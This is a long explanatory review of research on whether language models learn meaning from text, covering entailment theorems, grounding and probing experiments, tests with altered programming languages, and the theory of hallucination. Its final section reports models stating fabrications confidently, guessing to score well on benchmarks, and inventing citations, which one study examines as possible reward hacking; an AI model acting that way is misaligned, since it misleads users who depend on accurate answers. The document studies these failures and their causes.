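Let x be "I have two cats" and y be "I have a cat". Only people with two cats write x, and they choose each sentence with probability 1/3, so p(xy) and p(xx) are both 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27. Because these are equal, the test correctly finds that x entails y. In the other direction, p(yx) is also 1/27, but p(yy) is 13/108, more than three times as high, because people with one cat can also write y twice. The test therefore correctly finds that y does not entail x.

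Real writers do not choose true sentences at random. The philosopher Paul Grice held that people try to be truthful and informative without saying more than they need to. The 2022 paper models this with writers who favor sentences that tell the reader something new and avoid sentences that are long or complicated. The test for such writers is

p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

where $ marks the end of a text. The left side compares how often writers continue from x to y with how often they stop after x. The right side does the same for writers who have just written y and might repeat it. Repeating a sentence tells the reader nothing new, so the two sides match when y is just as redundant after x as it is after itself.

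Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 texts consist only of "I have a cat" and another 20 begin with that sentence twice, a ratio of 0.02. Suppose also that 500 texts consist only of "I have two cats" and another 10 begin with that sentence followed by "I have a cat", also a ratio of 0.02. Because the ratios match, "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat" under this test. If 100 texts begin with "I have two cats" followed by "One is orange", that ratio is 0.2. If texts that begin with "One is orange" twice are only 0.02 times as common as texts that consist only of that sentence, the two ratios differ by a factor of ten, so "I have two cats" does not entail "One is orange" under the test.

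Merrill and colleagues proved that an ideal model, one that has learned the true probability of every text, contains all the information this test needs. They later added a correction, because rare pairs of sentences that nearly contradict each other can also pass. The test also requires a lot of text. They estimate that someone who simply counted sentences would need about 10¹⁰ of them to test four-word sentences, roughly the training data of OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, and about 10¹⁷ to test ten-word sentences. A language model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but people so rarely repeat a sentence word for word that predicting repetitions badly barely increases its training loss.

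The test assumes that writers behave in a particular way, but another theorem in the same paper does not. It covers any relation between the meanings of sentences. An ideal model's probabilities are enough to recover the relation if, whenever two interpretations of the language disagree about it, some text is more probable under one than under the other. This condition is very weak, since it requires only that meaning make some difference to what people write. The theorem bears directly on Bender and Koller's premise, although it gives no method for recovering the relation.

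### A test that works backwards

Two years later, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on real models, from GPT-2 to Meta's Llama 2. They used sentence pairs that people had already labeled by whether the first sentence entailed the second. For each pair, they divided the left side of the formula by the right and took the logarithm. This gives a score of 0 for the entailed cat sentence above and about 2.3 for the orange cat. According to the theory, entailed sentences should score lower than sentences that add new information.

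The scores separated the two groups better than chance on all four general collections of sentence pairs, but entailed sentences tended to score higher, the opposite of what the theory predicted. This pattern held even when the researchers left out contradictory pairs, and it was generally stronger in models that were better at predicting text. Some specially constructed sentences, mainly those that depended on "and" or "or", did follow the theory.

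Merrill and colleagues searched books, news, Wikipedia and online reviews for sentences that the preceding five sentences already entailed. After checking by hand, they found that such sentences made up 0.24% to 1.88% of all sentences, depending on the source. If writers always avoided redundancy, the figure would be at most about 0.001%. Nearly half of the examples repeated an earlier point, and about a third were summaries or conclusions. For example, one reviewer complained at length that a bar's oysters were watery and tasted of salt, then added that they were disappointing.

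One possible explanation was that people repeat themselves in case the reader misses something. The researchers adjusted the test to cancel out this kind of repetition, but the results were still reversed. They now favor the explanation that when people argue for a conclusion, they often state it after its premises, even if an attentive reader could have drawn it, because the premises make it easier to take in. This account is preliminary and does not yet explain why "and" and "or" behave differently. The models' errors in estimating probabilities might also contribute.

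The reversal is stronger evidence against the theory of writers than against the idea that text contains information about entailment. But the researchers needed human judgements to discover which way the test worked. Someone with only the theory and the probabilities would have interpreted the scores backwards. Inferring meaning from text in this way requires an accurate account of why people write what they write.

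### Results from 2026

Two papers from August 2026 point in different directions. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) proves that a model which predicts tokens accurately also recovers the distribution of contexts in which each sufficiently frequent token occurs. The connection is Bayes' rule:

p(context | token) = p(token | context) × p(context) / p(token)

A model that is good at predicting when "stamp" comes next also contains information about the words that tend to appear around it. This fits Piantadosi and Hill's view that much of a word's meaning lies in its links with other words, at least as far as those links show up in the contexts where people use the word.

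Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, return to communicative intent, the kind of meaning that mattered most to Bender and Koller. They prove an upper limit on how often any system could identify what a speaker meant from the words of an utterance alone. Let M be the intended meaning, U the utterance and C the context, and let H measure uncertainty. Then

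H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The left side is the uncertainty that remains after someone reads the utterance. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that would remain if the reader also knew the context, which is usually small, and the second is how much knowing the context would reduce the uncertainty. The greater the uncertainty on the left, the lower the limit on accuracy. More training data cannot raise this limit, because the limit depends on how people use the language and not on the learner.

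Mandarin is a good test because its speakers can leave out pronouns. A speaker can ask "Have chewing gum?" and rely on the situation to show that she means "you". Cheng and Cotterell took about 905,000 short lines of Chinese television subtitles, a fifth of them with a missing pronoun, and trained classifiers to recover the pronoun from the internal activity of six models. They calculated an upper limit on accuracy of about 93%, and no model exceeded it. A simple rule that copied the pronoun if there was one and otherwise guessed "I" scored 85%, and the models did little better.

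The limit applies equally to a native speaker who sees one subtitle and nothing else. In this framework, "context" also includes the earlier conversation, which a chatbot usually receives as text. Cheng and Cotterell treat their result as a limit on learning too, since a system cannot learn what it cannot represent. But missing the scene does not reduce a native speaker's knowledge of Mandarin. The theorem limits how much a single utterance conveys, whereas Bender and Koller's premise was about what a learner could work out from an entire corpus.

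### Equality without reference

The positive results all concern relations between expressions, such as equality, entailment and occurring in similar contexts. A learner could get these right without knowing what any of the expressions stand for. In the language of sums, suppose that "2" stood for −2, "6" for −6, "8" for −8 and so on. "2+6" would still equal "8", because −2 and −6 add up to −8, and the assertion oracle would give the same answer to every query. The emulator would still output 9 for "2+6", but 9 is a position in a list and does not reveal what number the expression stands for.

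A richer language removes some of this freedom. If it also contains multiplication, the reversed interpretation no longer fits, because "2×3" has to equal "6", but −2 times −3 is 6, not −6. Ordinary text adds far more such constraints, for instance by connecting "eight" with "octopus" and "arms", but these are still connections between words. Merrill and colleagues accepted in 2021 that if meaning is the link from words to things in the world, a system without grounding does not have it in any direct sense. Harnad disagrees with Piantadosi and Hill about whether meaning has to include such a link, and the theorems do not settle that question.

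## Experiments that separate form from meaning in models

The theorems describe idealised learners. To find out what actual models have learned, researchers change a text's meaning while keeping its form, or rephrase it while keeping its meaning, and check whether the model's answers or internal activity change too. Many of these experiments use programming languages because a program's meaning is exact, and a computer can run the program and record what it does at every step.

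### Tracking a robot

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2024) trained a model from scratch on programs for Karel, a simulated robot from Stanford's introductory programming course. Karel moves around an 8 × 8 grid of obstacles and markers and obeys five commands: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. Each of the 500,000 training texts contained five starting grids, the five grids a program produces from them, and then the program. None included the grids produced partway through a run.

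The model had 350 million parameters and was trained only to predict the next token. Jin and Rinard gave it new sets of starting and finishing grids and had it write a program that would turn each start into its finish. For the first half of training, about 10% of its programs worked. At one point it output nine "pick up a marker" commands for every request. In the third quarter of training, its programs became much more varied, but the share that worked rose only to 25%. In the last quarter, the variety hardly changed, while the share that worked climbed to 92.4%. Jin and Rinard call the middle stage syntax acquisition and the last stage semantics acquisition. The label "syntax" is slightly misleading, since they allowed the model to output only valid commands throughout, so in the middle stage it learned the typical make-up of programs, not their grammar.

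A model might write correct programs without keeping track of the robot, so the researchers also trained probes on the model's internal activity. After each command, the probes tried to read three facts: which way the robot was facing, how far it was from its starting point, and whether an obstacle was in front of it. The simplest probe had a combined accuracy of 63.2% and the most complex one 82.3%. In the second half of training, both accuracies rose almost in step with the share of programs that worked.

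Such results are hard to interpret, however, because a probe is also a small learning system. Suppose the model's activity contained only a list of the starting grids and the commands so far. A probe trained on the right answers might learn to calculate the robot's position from that list. The usual control, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019, is to train a second probe on random labels and measure its accuracy. But random labels are unrelated to the structure of a program, so this control would not detect a probe that had learned to run programs.

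Jin and Rinard kept the model's activity the same and changed what the commands meant. In one version, "turn left" and "turn right" swapped meanings. They worked out where the robot would have gone under these mirrored rules and trained new probes to predict that from the model's activity. If the activity contained only a list of commands, the mirrored rules should have been as easy to apply as the real ones, but they were slightly harder. The accuracy of a probe of medium complexity fell from 79.1% to 76.7%, and that of the simplest probe fell from 63.2% to 57.3%. In a more drastic version, every command changed meaning ("turn right", for example, moved the robot forward), and the medium probe's accuracy fell to 66.7%.

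Only these gaps are evidence about the model. The most complex probe still scored 76.1% under the drastic rules, which the model had never learned, so the probe was evidently working out much of the answer itself. The larger gaps are also less convincing than they look, because the drastic rules make four of the five commands turn the robot instead of two, and a robot that turns more often is harder to track. The mirrored rules are a fairer comparison because they are exactly as difficult as the real ones. One would expect only a small gap here even if the model did represent the robot's true path, since a probe could often find that path and reflect it. The mirrored gap was close to zero early in training and widened as the model learned to write working programs, which is difficult to explain if the model stored only commands.

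Another possible explanation is that the model copied traces of the finishing grids, which were part of its input. Those grids show where the robot ends up under the real rules, so traces of them might help a probe for the real rules more than a probe for altered ones. Bender and Koller exempted software tests from their argument and could add that grids before and after a run resemble such tests, but their exemption was for learners equipped to interpret tests, and nobody had equipped this model to do that.

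### Cutting the link between a scene and a word

Even a perfect probe would show only that information is present. A model could represent the robot's position and never use it. To find out whether a model uses a representation, researchers have to alter that representation and see what changes.

In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) used transcripts of conversations between children and adults to separate form from meaning. The transcripts include notes on what was happening, such as a child taking a book from her mother. The researchers gave every word two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and one for speech. The model had to learn any connection between "book" in the notes and "book" in speech from the data, just as it would for "book" and "train".

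The next test used 100 common nouns. For "book", the notes mentioned a book in one condition and something else, such as a toy, in the other. In both, the speech was "I love this" and the model had to predict "book". As training went on, the noun became more and more predictable when the notes matched it, but not when they didn't. Early on, the effect was strongest for words whose token in the notes and token in speech had often appeared close together in training. Later, this co-occurrence explained less and less of the effect, even though the effect kept growing.

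To find where the model connects the scene to the word, Wu, Ma and their co-authors examined its attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. In a model with 12 layers, they found about seven heads, mostly in layers 7 and 8, that carried information from the object in the scene to the point where the model predicts the spoken word. When they switched these heads off, the average penalty −log p for the right word rose from 4.77 to 5.62, so its typical probability fell by roughly half. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads left the penalty almost unchanged at 4.76, which shows that the model used these particular heads to get from the scene to the word.

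The "scene" in this first experiment was also text, so the heads connected one symbol with another, as Harnad's dictionary does. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this setting can be seen as a study of how symbols are tied to each other. They repeated the test with dialogues about photographs, which reached the model through a vision network never trained on text. To create the wrong scene, they painted over the object with image-editing software. Switching off the relevant heads raised the penalty from 7.69 to 8.40, compared with 7.87 for random heads. The effect is smaller, but these heads connect words to images, which is closer to what Harnad had in mind.

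An LSTM, an older type of network that compresses everything it has read into a fixed-size memory, learned almost no connection from the same transcripts. Predicting text is therefore not always enough, and it seems to matter whether a network can look back at the scene. The models in these experiments were tiny by current standards. The researchers found similar heads in a full-sized model, LLaVA-1.5-7B from 2023, but did not systematically switch them off.

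### Words and pictures that never met

Those models received scenes and words together. A model trained on text alone has only the relations among words, which might fit more than one interpretation, as they did in the reversed number system. But if a language model arranges words in much the same way as a vision model arranges pictures, one could in principle align the two arrangements to find which word goes with which kind of picture.

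Some researchers have done this on a small scale. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* describes work by Schnaus and colleagues, who matched ten categories of pictures to ten words without any labelled examples. In the best cases, they matched all ten correctly. A larger version of the method, which sorted individual pictures into ten categories, was right 51.1% of the time, against 10% for guessing. In a simulation by Aho and colleagues, a learner that already knew 21 words correctly matched two new words to two new pictures about 80% of the time, rising to about 90% with 83 known words, against 50% for guessing. The octopus would therefore benefit from a few labelled pictures but would still make many mistakes.

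How far the resemblance extends is a matter of dispute. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis", according to which models of all kinds converge on one shared representation of reality as they improve. Their main evidence came from 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture, they took the k pictures that a vision model considered most similar, and the k captions that a language model considered most similar to the picture's own caption. The score is the proportion of these neighbors that the two lists have in common:

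score = |picture neighbors ∩ caption neighbors| / k

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated this with k = 10 and got an average score of 0.135, or between one and two shared neighbors out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million pictures, the score fell to 0.008. Among 1,024 pictures, a car's nearest neighbor in both models may be the only other car. Among millions, its nearest neighbors in the vision model are cars photographed from the same angle, whereas those in the language model are captions about the same make of car. Agreement held steady when the neighborhood always covered 1% of the collection. The two kinds of model therefore share broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently, and this difference persisted with more capable language models.

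Other work from 2026 narrows the claim in different ways. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) attributes most of the apparent agreement in overall geometry to network size, but finds that agreement about near neighbors remains after correcting for size. Koepke and colleagues reply that in a collection of about 1,000 items, even near neighbors reflect only broad categories. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes which items are related from the exact distances between them. After a similar correction, the pattern of relations still converged in vision and language models, even across the whole collection, but the distances converged much less.

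Some similarity also exists before training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that untrained networks resembled one another more than trained ones did. A high similarity score between two language models may therefore reflect their shared design more than the world. The same paper reports that trained models resembled each other most on hard problems, where their reasoning failed.

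None of this supports a single shared picture of reality, but Piantadosi and Hill's account of meaning doesn't depend on one. Text and pictures share only one part of the relations among words, the broad categories. Captions rarely mention finer detail, such as the angle of a car.

### Familiar sentence patterns

A model may represent meaning and still rely on form to produce an answer. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) prompted a trained model with "Where is Paris located?" and it output "France". It still output "France" when they replaced every word except "Paris" with a random word of the same part of speech, giving "Quickly sit Paris clouded?"

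The example isn't typical of the results. The researchers trained OLMo-2, a family of open models, on 21,606 statements in which each type of fact, such as the country a place is in or the author of a book, had its own grammatical pattern. The largest version, with 13 billion parameters, then gave the expected answer 93% of the time when they replaced words with synonyms, and just as often when they used opposites, as in "Where is Paris undefined?" With random words, it gave the expected answer only 13% of the time, and no version exceeded 24%, so the models did respond differently when a question made no sense at all.

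The result for opposites is more troubling, although people make similar errors. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know the story is about Noah. A reader can overlook one odd word in a familiar question and still understand the rest.

Shaib and her co-authors put more weight on another finding, that accuracy fell from 94% to 40% when they asked for a fact in the grammatical pattern that belonged to a different type of fact. But they had deliberately made the training statements vague, so that a statement about Paris and France mentioned only some "fundamental association" between the two. The grammatical pattern was the main clue to whether the blank called for a country or an author, so a model that relied on it had learned a real regularity in the data. The experiment shows how readily a model will treat grammar as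 a clue to content, but not that grammar outweighs the words when the words make the content clear.

Shaib and colleagues also tested models that were already in use. When judging whether a message was positive or negative, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 69% on familiar patterns and 36% on unfamiliar ones. The researchers could not check which patterns were in its training data, so they counted a pattern as familiar if the model had already answered correctly with it. This method produces some of the drop by itself, because the "unfamiliar" patterns are the ones on which the model had already failed. They did not test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Nearly all leading models now do this, so the results may not apply to them.

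### Changing what the symbols mean

A cleaner way to test whether a model follows meaning or habit is to tell it that familiar symbols have new meanings. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with a benchmark called PLSemanticsBench. Each model received a program in a small C-like language created for the benchmark, along with the language's complete formal rules. The model had to work out the final value of every variable.

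They then altered the language in two ways. In one version, they swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that "+" meant subtraction and "<" meant "greater than". In the other, they replaced the symbols with letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which almost never appears in training data. In both cases, the supplied rules contained everything the model needed. The researchers also checked that models could read the notation by having them match individual rules to English descriptions, and most scored close to 100%.

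The table shows, for three of the 11 models, the share of programs for which the model got every final value right. The median length is 19 lines for the human-written programs and 794 for the machine-generated ones.

| Model and programs | Usual symbols | Traded meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B, human-written | 95% | 3% | 77% |
| GPT-5-mini, human-written | 100% | 79% | 99% |
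| Gemini 2.5 Pro, human-written | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini, machine-generated | 55% | 17% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, machine-generated | 69% | 39% | 47% |

The first row is the most informative. DeepSeek-Qwen 32B got 77% right with the unfamiliar script, which it could do only by applying the rules it had been given. It almost always failed when "+" meant subtraction, but given that result, the failure looks like habit rather than an inability to follow rules. The test is also strict, since reading a single "+" as addition usually makes the final answer wrong.

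Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, overcame the habit on short programs, so the problem is not inherent in language models. It did much worse on long programs in both altered languages. Length was part of the difficulty, since Gemini got only 69% of the long programs right even with the usual symbols. When models had to write out every step of a short program and the rule used for each, only four scored above zero, and Gemini did best with 32%. It did no worse when the symbols traded meanings, scoring 35%, which suggests that the difficulty here was keeping track of many steps, not the meaning of the symbols.

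Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, wanted to remove that difficulty. In their test, PrEx, the model only has to decide whether a program will run or stop with an error and, if it stops, which rule it breaks. They took 491 valid programs and inserted one of five errors into copies of each, such as a division by zero or a "break" command outside a loop, which gave them 2,946 programs in total. They tested only open models with at most 32 billion parameters.

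These results seem to reverse the earlier ones. On human-written programs, the median drop was 19 percentage points when symbols swapped meanings and 32 points with new symbols. The design of the test probably explains much of this. Swapping meanings left "break", "continue" and the remainder sign "%" as they were, so among the five errors only division by zero looked different. A model that ignored the new rules could still be right about roughly 83% of the programs. The three best models scored between 71% and 81%, so there is little sign that they used the new rules. The new symbols disguised nearly everything. Even so, two of those three models did better with new symbols than with swapped meanings, in line with PLSemanticsBench.

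### Programming in an unfamiliar language

The altered versions of C tested whether models could run programs. Writing programs in a language the model has never seen is harder, because it has to express its solution in forms it has never used. Bannihatti Kumar, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Syntax Without Semantics*, invented a language called PyLang to test this. PyLang borrows its punctuation from C and JavaScript but has no "for" loops and no built-in functions for tasks such as sorting a list or splitting a line of input, so the programmer has to build these from simpler parts.

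They fine-tuned the Chinese open model Qwen3 at three sizes on solutions to 2,250 problems. One copy of each model learned from solutions in PyLang and another from Python solutions to the same problems. They then tested both copies on 352 new problems:

| Qwen3 model | PyLang solved, before training | PyLang solved, after | Python solved, after | PyLang syntax errors, before | PyLang syntax errors, after |
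|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 0% | 36.1% | 47.7% | 100% | 4.5% |
| 8 billion parameters | 0% | 38.6% | 57.4% | 94.6% | 4.2% |
| 32 billion parameters | 7.4% | 47.2% | 63.6% | 77.2% | 2.5% |

Training almost eliminated syntax errors, but the models still solved fewer problems in PyLang than in Python. Further training, including a method that rewarded programs for passing tests, did not close the gap. The paper's title overstates this result, because a model that solves 47.2% of new problems in PyLang has learned a good deal about what its commands do. The comparison also favors Python because its ready-made functions make many of the problems easier for anyone. On problems that hardly need such functions, the largest model's gap was 13 points, which better measures what the training failed to teach.

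Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model, solved 16.5% of the problems in PyLang, compared with 87.5% in Python. It had the full PyLang specification in its prompt but no training in the language. Adding a few examples of working PyLang code and a warning about one unsupported feature raised its score to 58%. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues had another model judge whether Sonnet's PyLang and Python solutions used the same method. They did in 79% of cases, about the same rate as for its Python and Java solutions, two languages it handles well. Sonnet usually found the right method and then made a mistake in the code, for instance by using a feature that PyLang lacks.

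The smaller models failed in a different way. When the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 solved a problem in Python but failed in PyLang, its PyLang attempt used a different method in 58% of cases, compared with 16% for Sonnet 4.5. Bannihatti Kumar and his co-authors conclude that models understand algorithms independently of any language and lack only the fluency to express them. The Sonnet results fit that conclusion, but the evidence for the smaller models is mixed. They also note that the internal representations of the PyLang and Python copies remained nearly identical, but this is weak evidence because both copies started from the same model and were trained only briefly.

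Sonnet could not run its PyLang programs before submitting them, whereas human programmers run their code constantly. Two studies by overlapping teams show how much this can matter. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) collected 80 problems that the best models solve every time in Python or JavaScript. Five leading models solved between 0% and 11% of them in deliberately obscure languages such as Brainfuck, in which every program is a long string made from a few punctuation marks.

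Three months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested newer models that could edit files and run their code before submitting it. GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, solved 99.7% of the problems across four of the languages, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%. These were the strongest models in the experiments described here, and more capable ones have appeared since. The 11% score from March was therefore a poor guide to what models could do with an unfamiliar language by June, once they had the tools programmers normally use.

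The two models often succeeded by avoiding writing directly in the unfamiliar language. On one problem, Opus 4.6 first wrote a Brainfuck program by hand, which failed the tests. It then wrote a Python program that generated a Brainfuck program about 13 times as long, which passed. With this approach prohibited, Opus solved 27 of the 80 Brainfuck problems instead of 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29 instead of 79. The approach still depends on meaning, because writing the generator requires knowing exactly what each Brainfuck symbol does. But the model can keep track of the details in a language it knows well, and running the result reveals any mistake about the symbols.

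Access to an interpreter did not help every model. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the same tools and solved only 4 of the 80 Brainfuck problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12, and still solved 12 after Sharma and colleagues gave it a written description of Opus's strategy. When they gave it a small Python library for generating Brainfuck, which contained no solutions to the problems, it solved 64. Sonnet could evidently use the strategy once it had the library, but could not write that code itself.

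## Why models state falsehoods fluently and confidently

In the programming experiments, running the code showed the model where it had gone wrong. Most factual questions have no similar check, and a wrong answer can look exactly like a right one. In November 2025, researchers asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered with "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude with an investment fund, and DeepSeek with "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none said it did not know. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods, presented as fact, "hallucinations".

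The PGGB test comes from a group at OpenAI and Georgia Tech whose explanation of hallucination has been central to the debate since it was published. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) set it out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, and a revised version appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). They argue that pretraining makes some errors practically unavoidable, even if the training text contains none, and that the way models are scored afterwards gives developers little reason to train them not to guess.

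### From writing to classifying

The first part starts with a set of plausible texts, divided into valid texts V and errors E. The error rate, err, is the probability that the model generates a text in E. Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains no errors, so that any errors the model makes must have another cause.

They then set up a second task, the "Is-It-Valid" problem, in which a classifier has to sort texts into valid ones and errors. Half of the test consists of valid texts, in the proportions in which people write them, and the other half of errors picked at random, each equally likely. A language model can do this task without further training because it assigns a probability to every text. If the probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, the text counts as valid, and otherwise it counts as an error. Let err_iiv be the share of the test that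 this classifier gets wrong. The theorem is

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last two terms are usually small, so the model generates errors at least about twice as often as it misclassifies them.

Suppose the texts are the birthdays of 1,000 people, all mentioned equally often. There are 1,000 valid texts and 364,000 errors, since each person has 364 wrong dates. The training data includes 800 of the birthdays, and the model has learned them. It has only the names of the other 200 people, so it spreads each person's share of the probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365,000, just below the threshold of 1/364,000, so the classifier rejects them all, including the true one. The 200 rejected true birthdays are a fifth of the valid texts, which make up half the test, so err_iiv is 0.1. With δ at zero, the theorem implies that at least 19.7% of the birthdays the model generates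 will be wrong, and the actual figure is 19.9%.

The general proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. The first is accepting an error. This happens only when the model gives the text a probability above 1/|E|, and the text makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's. The second is rejecting valid texts. Suppose the rejected texts make up 20% of what people write. A calibrated model then gives about 20% of its probability to texts below the threshold. Each valid text among them gets at most 1/|E|, so together they hold only a little of that probability, at most |V|/|E|, and the rest goes to errors.

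A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Here δ measures how far the model is from a weak form of calibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and how often people write those texts. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because a model with a large δ is easy to improve. For example, if the model gives these texts too little probability overall, scaling up all their probabilities lowers the training loss.

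A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors. This is consistent with the theorem, because such a model predicts ordinary text very badly and its δ is close to 1. Adding admissions of ignorance to the training text would not remove the problem. The model would learn how often people admit ignorance, but people do so when they lack a fact themselves, and the model may lack different facts.

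### Facts that appear only once

The theorem predicts more errors when the classification is harder. Spelling is easy to classify because "Greetings" occurs in a vast number of texts and "Greatings" in very few, and many other words follow the same patterns. A model can therefore tell valid spellings from invalid ones and rarely misspells anything. Birthdays follow no pattern, so memorising a million of them would not help anyone guess the next one.

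Kalai and colleagues can estimate the error rate for facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, by counting singletons, the facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts are singletons, a base model (one that has only been pretrained) should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Facts that appear only once in the training data matter, even though the model may well have learned them, because we can use them to estimate how many facts do not appear at all. This method goes back to Alan Turing. If we remove one birthday statement from the training data at random, there is a 20% chance that it was the only statement about that person and that the remaining data do not contain the birthday. A new question about someone's birthday is in nearly the same position as the removed statement, so the chance that the data lack the answer is also about 20%.

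The exact version of the result subtracts some corrections. For birthdays, with a share sr of singletons among N training examples, it states that with a probability of at least 99%

err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If sr is 20% and δ is zero, the bound guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% with a million examples and about 18% with 100 million. It approaches 20% only with a very large collection of facts, which pretraining data provide. The bound is close to the best possible, because Kalai and his co-authors describe a calibrated learner whose error rate is barely higher than sr. They report that a follow-up study by Miao and Kearns largely confirmed the relationship between hallucination, singletons and calibration.

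Country capitals appear many times in training data, and models rarely get them wrong, as the theory predicts. The theory works less well for references to books and articles. Authors, publishers and libraries all list the same publications, so few should appear only once in the data, yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues admit this and suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store titles, compared with a database. They explain letter-counting errors in a similar way. In ten separate trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", although there is only one. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out first and counted correctly.

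Other errors come from outdated or false statements in the training text, which may explain Muse Spark's outdated election date. The theorem assumes the training text has no such statements, because they can only increase errors.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

These results cover base models, which developers train much further before release. The second part of the explanation is that this training has not removed the guessing because most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. "I don't know" always scores zero, while a guess sometimes scores a point, so a model that guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, could give some, but perhaps less than it would give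 a fair answer containing a hallucination.

Two OpenAI models showed this effect when Kalai and colleagues tested them on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The researchers first asked the questions unchanged, then added an instruction to always make a best guess.

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
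| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Of the two models in the first two rows, o4-mini has the higher accuracy but gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. A developer who chose between them by accuracy alone would pick the less reliable one.

The proposed remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. If t is the confidence a model should have before it answers, a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points, a correct one earns 1 and "I don't know" scores 0. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 preprint prints 2 here, evidently by mistake.) A model that is right with probability p can then expect

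p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

points from answering, which is above zero only if p is above 0.75. With an 80% chance of being right it gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and with a 60% chance it loses 0.6.

Stating the penalty for a wrong answer matters because the right amount of caution depends on how the answer will be used. A made-up acronym does little harm, but an invented weight limit for an elevator could kill someone. Without a stated penalty, a model has to apply one level of caution to every question, which will be too little for some or too much for others.

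Some benchmarks have begun to penalize false answers. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis removed MMLU-Pro, one of the nine benchmarks that give no credit for uncertainty, from version 4.0 of its index of model performance and added a test that subtracts points for wrong answers. The company's version of a legal benchmark now gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion. In finance, *AgenticFinBench* (2026) reports scores with and without a deduction for false claims. With the deduction, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from first place to fourth, and GPT-5.6 Sol rose from fifth to first. The legal and financial benchmarks penalize invention but do not obviously reward a model for admitting that it can't do the task, which is the behavior that Kalai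 and his co-authors most want to encourage.

It is harder to show that rewards during training cause hallucination. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested twelve versions of open models, from base models to fully trained assistants, on 900 questions about court cases, science and medicine. He registered his predictions before querying any of the models. Training after pretraining raised the rate of fabricated citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations also raised the rate by 47.8 percentage points more in the further-trained versions than in the base models. Both results fit the idea that training rewards answers that look well supported. But Naboulsi had also predicted that the rise would be steepest where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and it was not. The further-trained models also cite more sources, which gives them more chances to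 invent one, and they may produce citations on request simply because they have learned to follow instructions. Naboulsi concludes that reward is a possible but unproven cause. Settling the question would require changing only the reward during training.

### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

Another argument is that no change in scoring could eliminate hallucination entirely. In 2024, Xu and colleagues used the theory of computation to prove that every language model must hallucinate on some input. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) restates the proof. All possible models can be listed as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible inputs as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. We can then define a "truth" f so that the correct answer for s₀ differs from h₀'s output, the correct answer for s₁ differs from h₁'s output, and so on down the list. Every model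 is on the list, so every model is wrong about at least one input.

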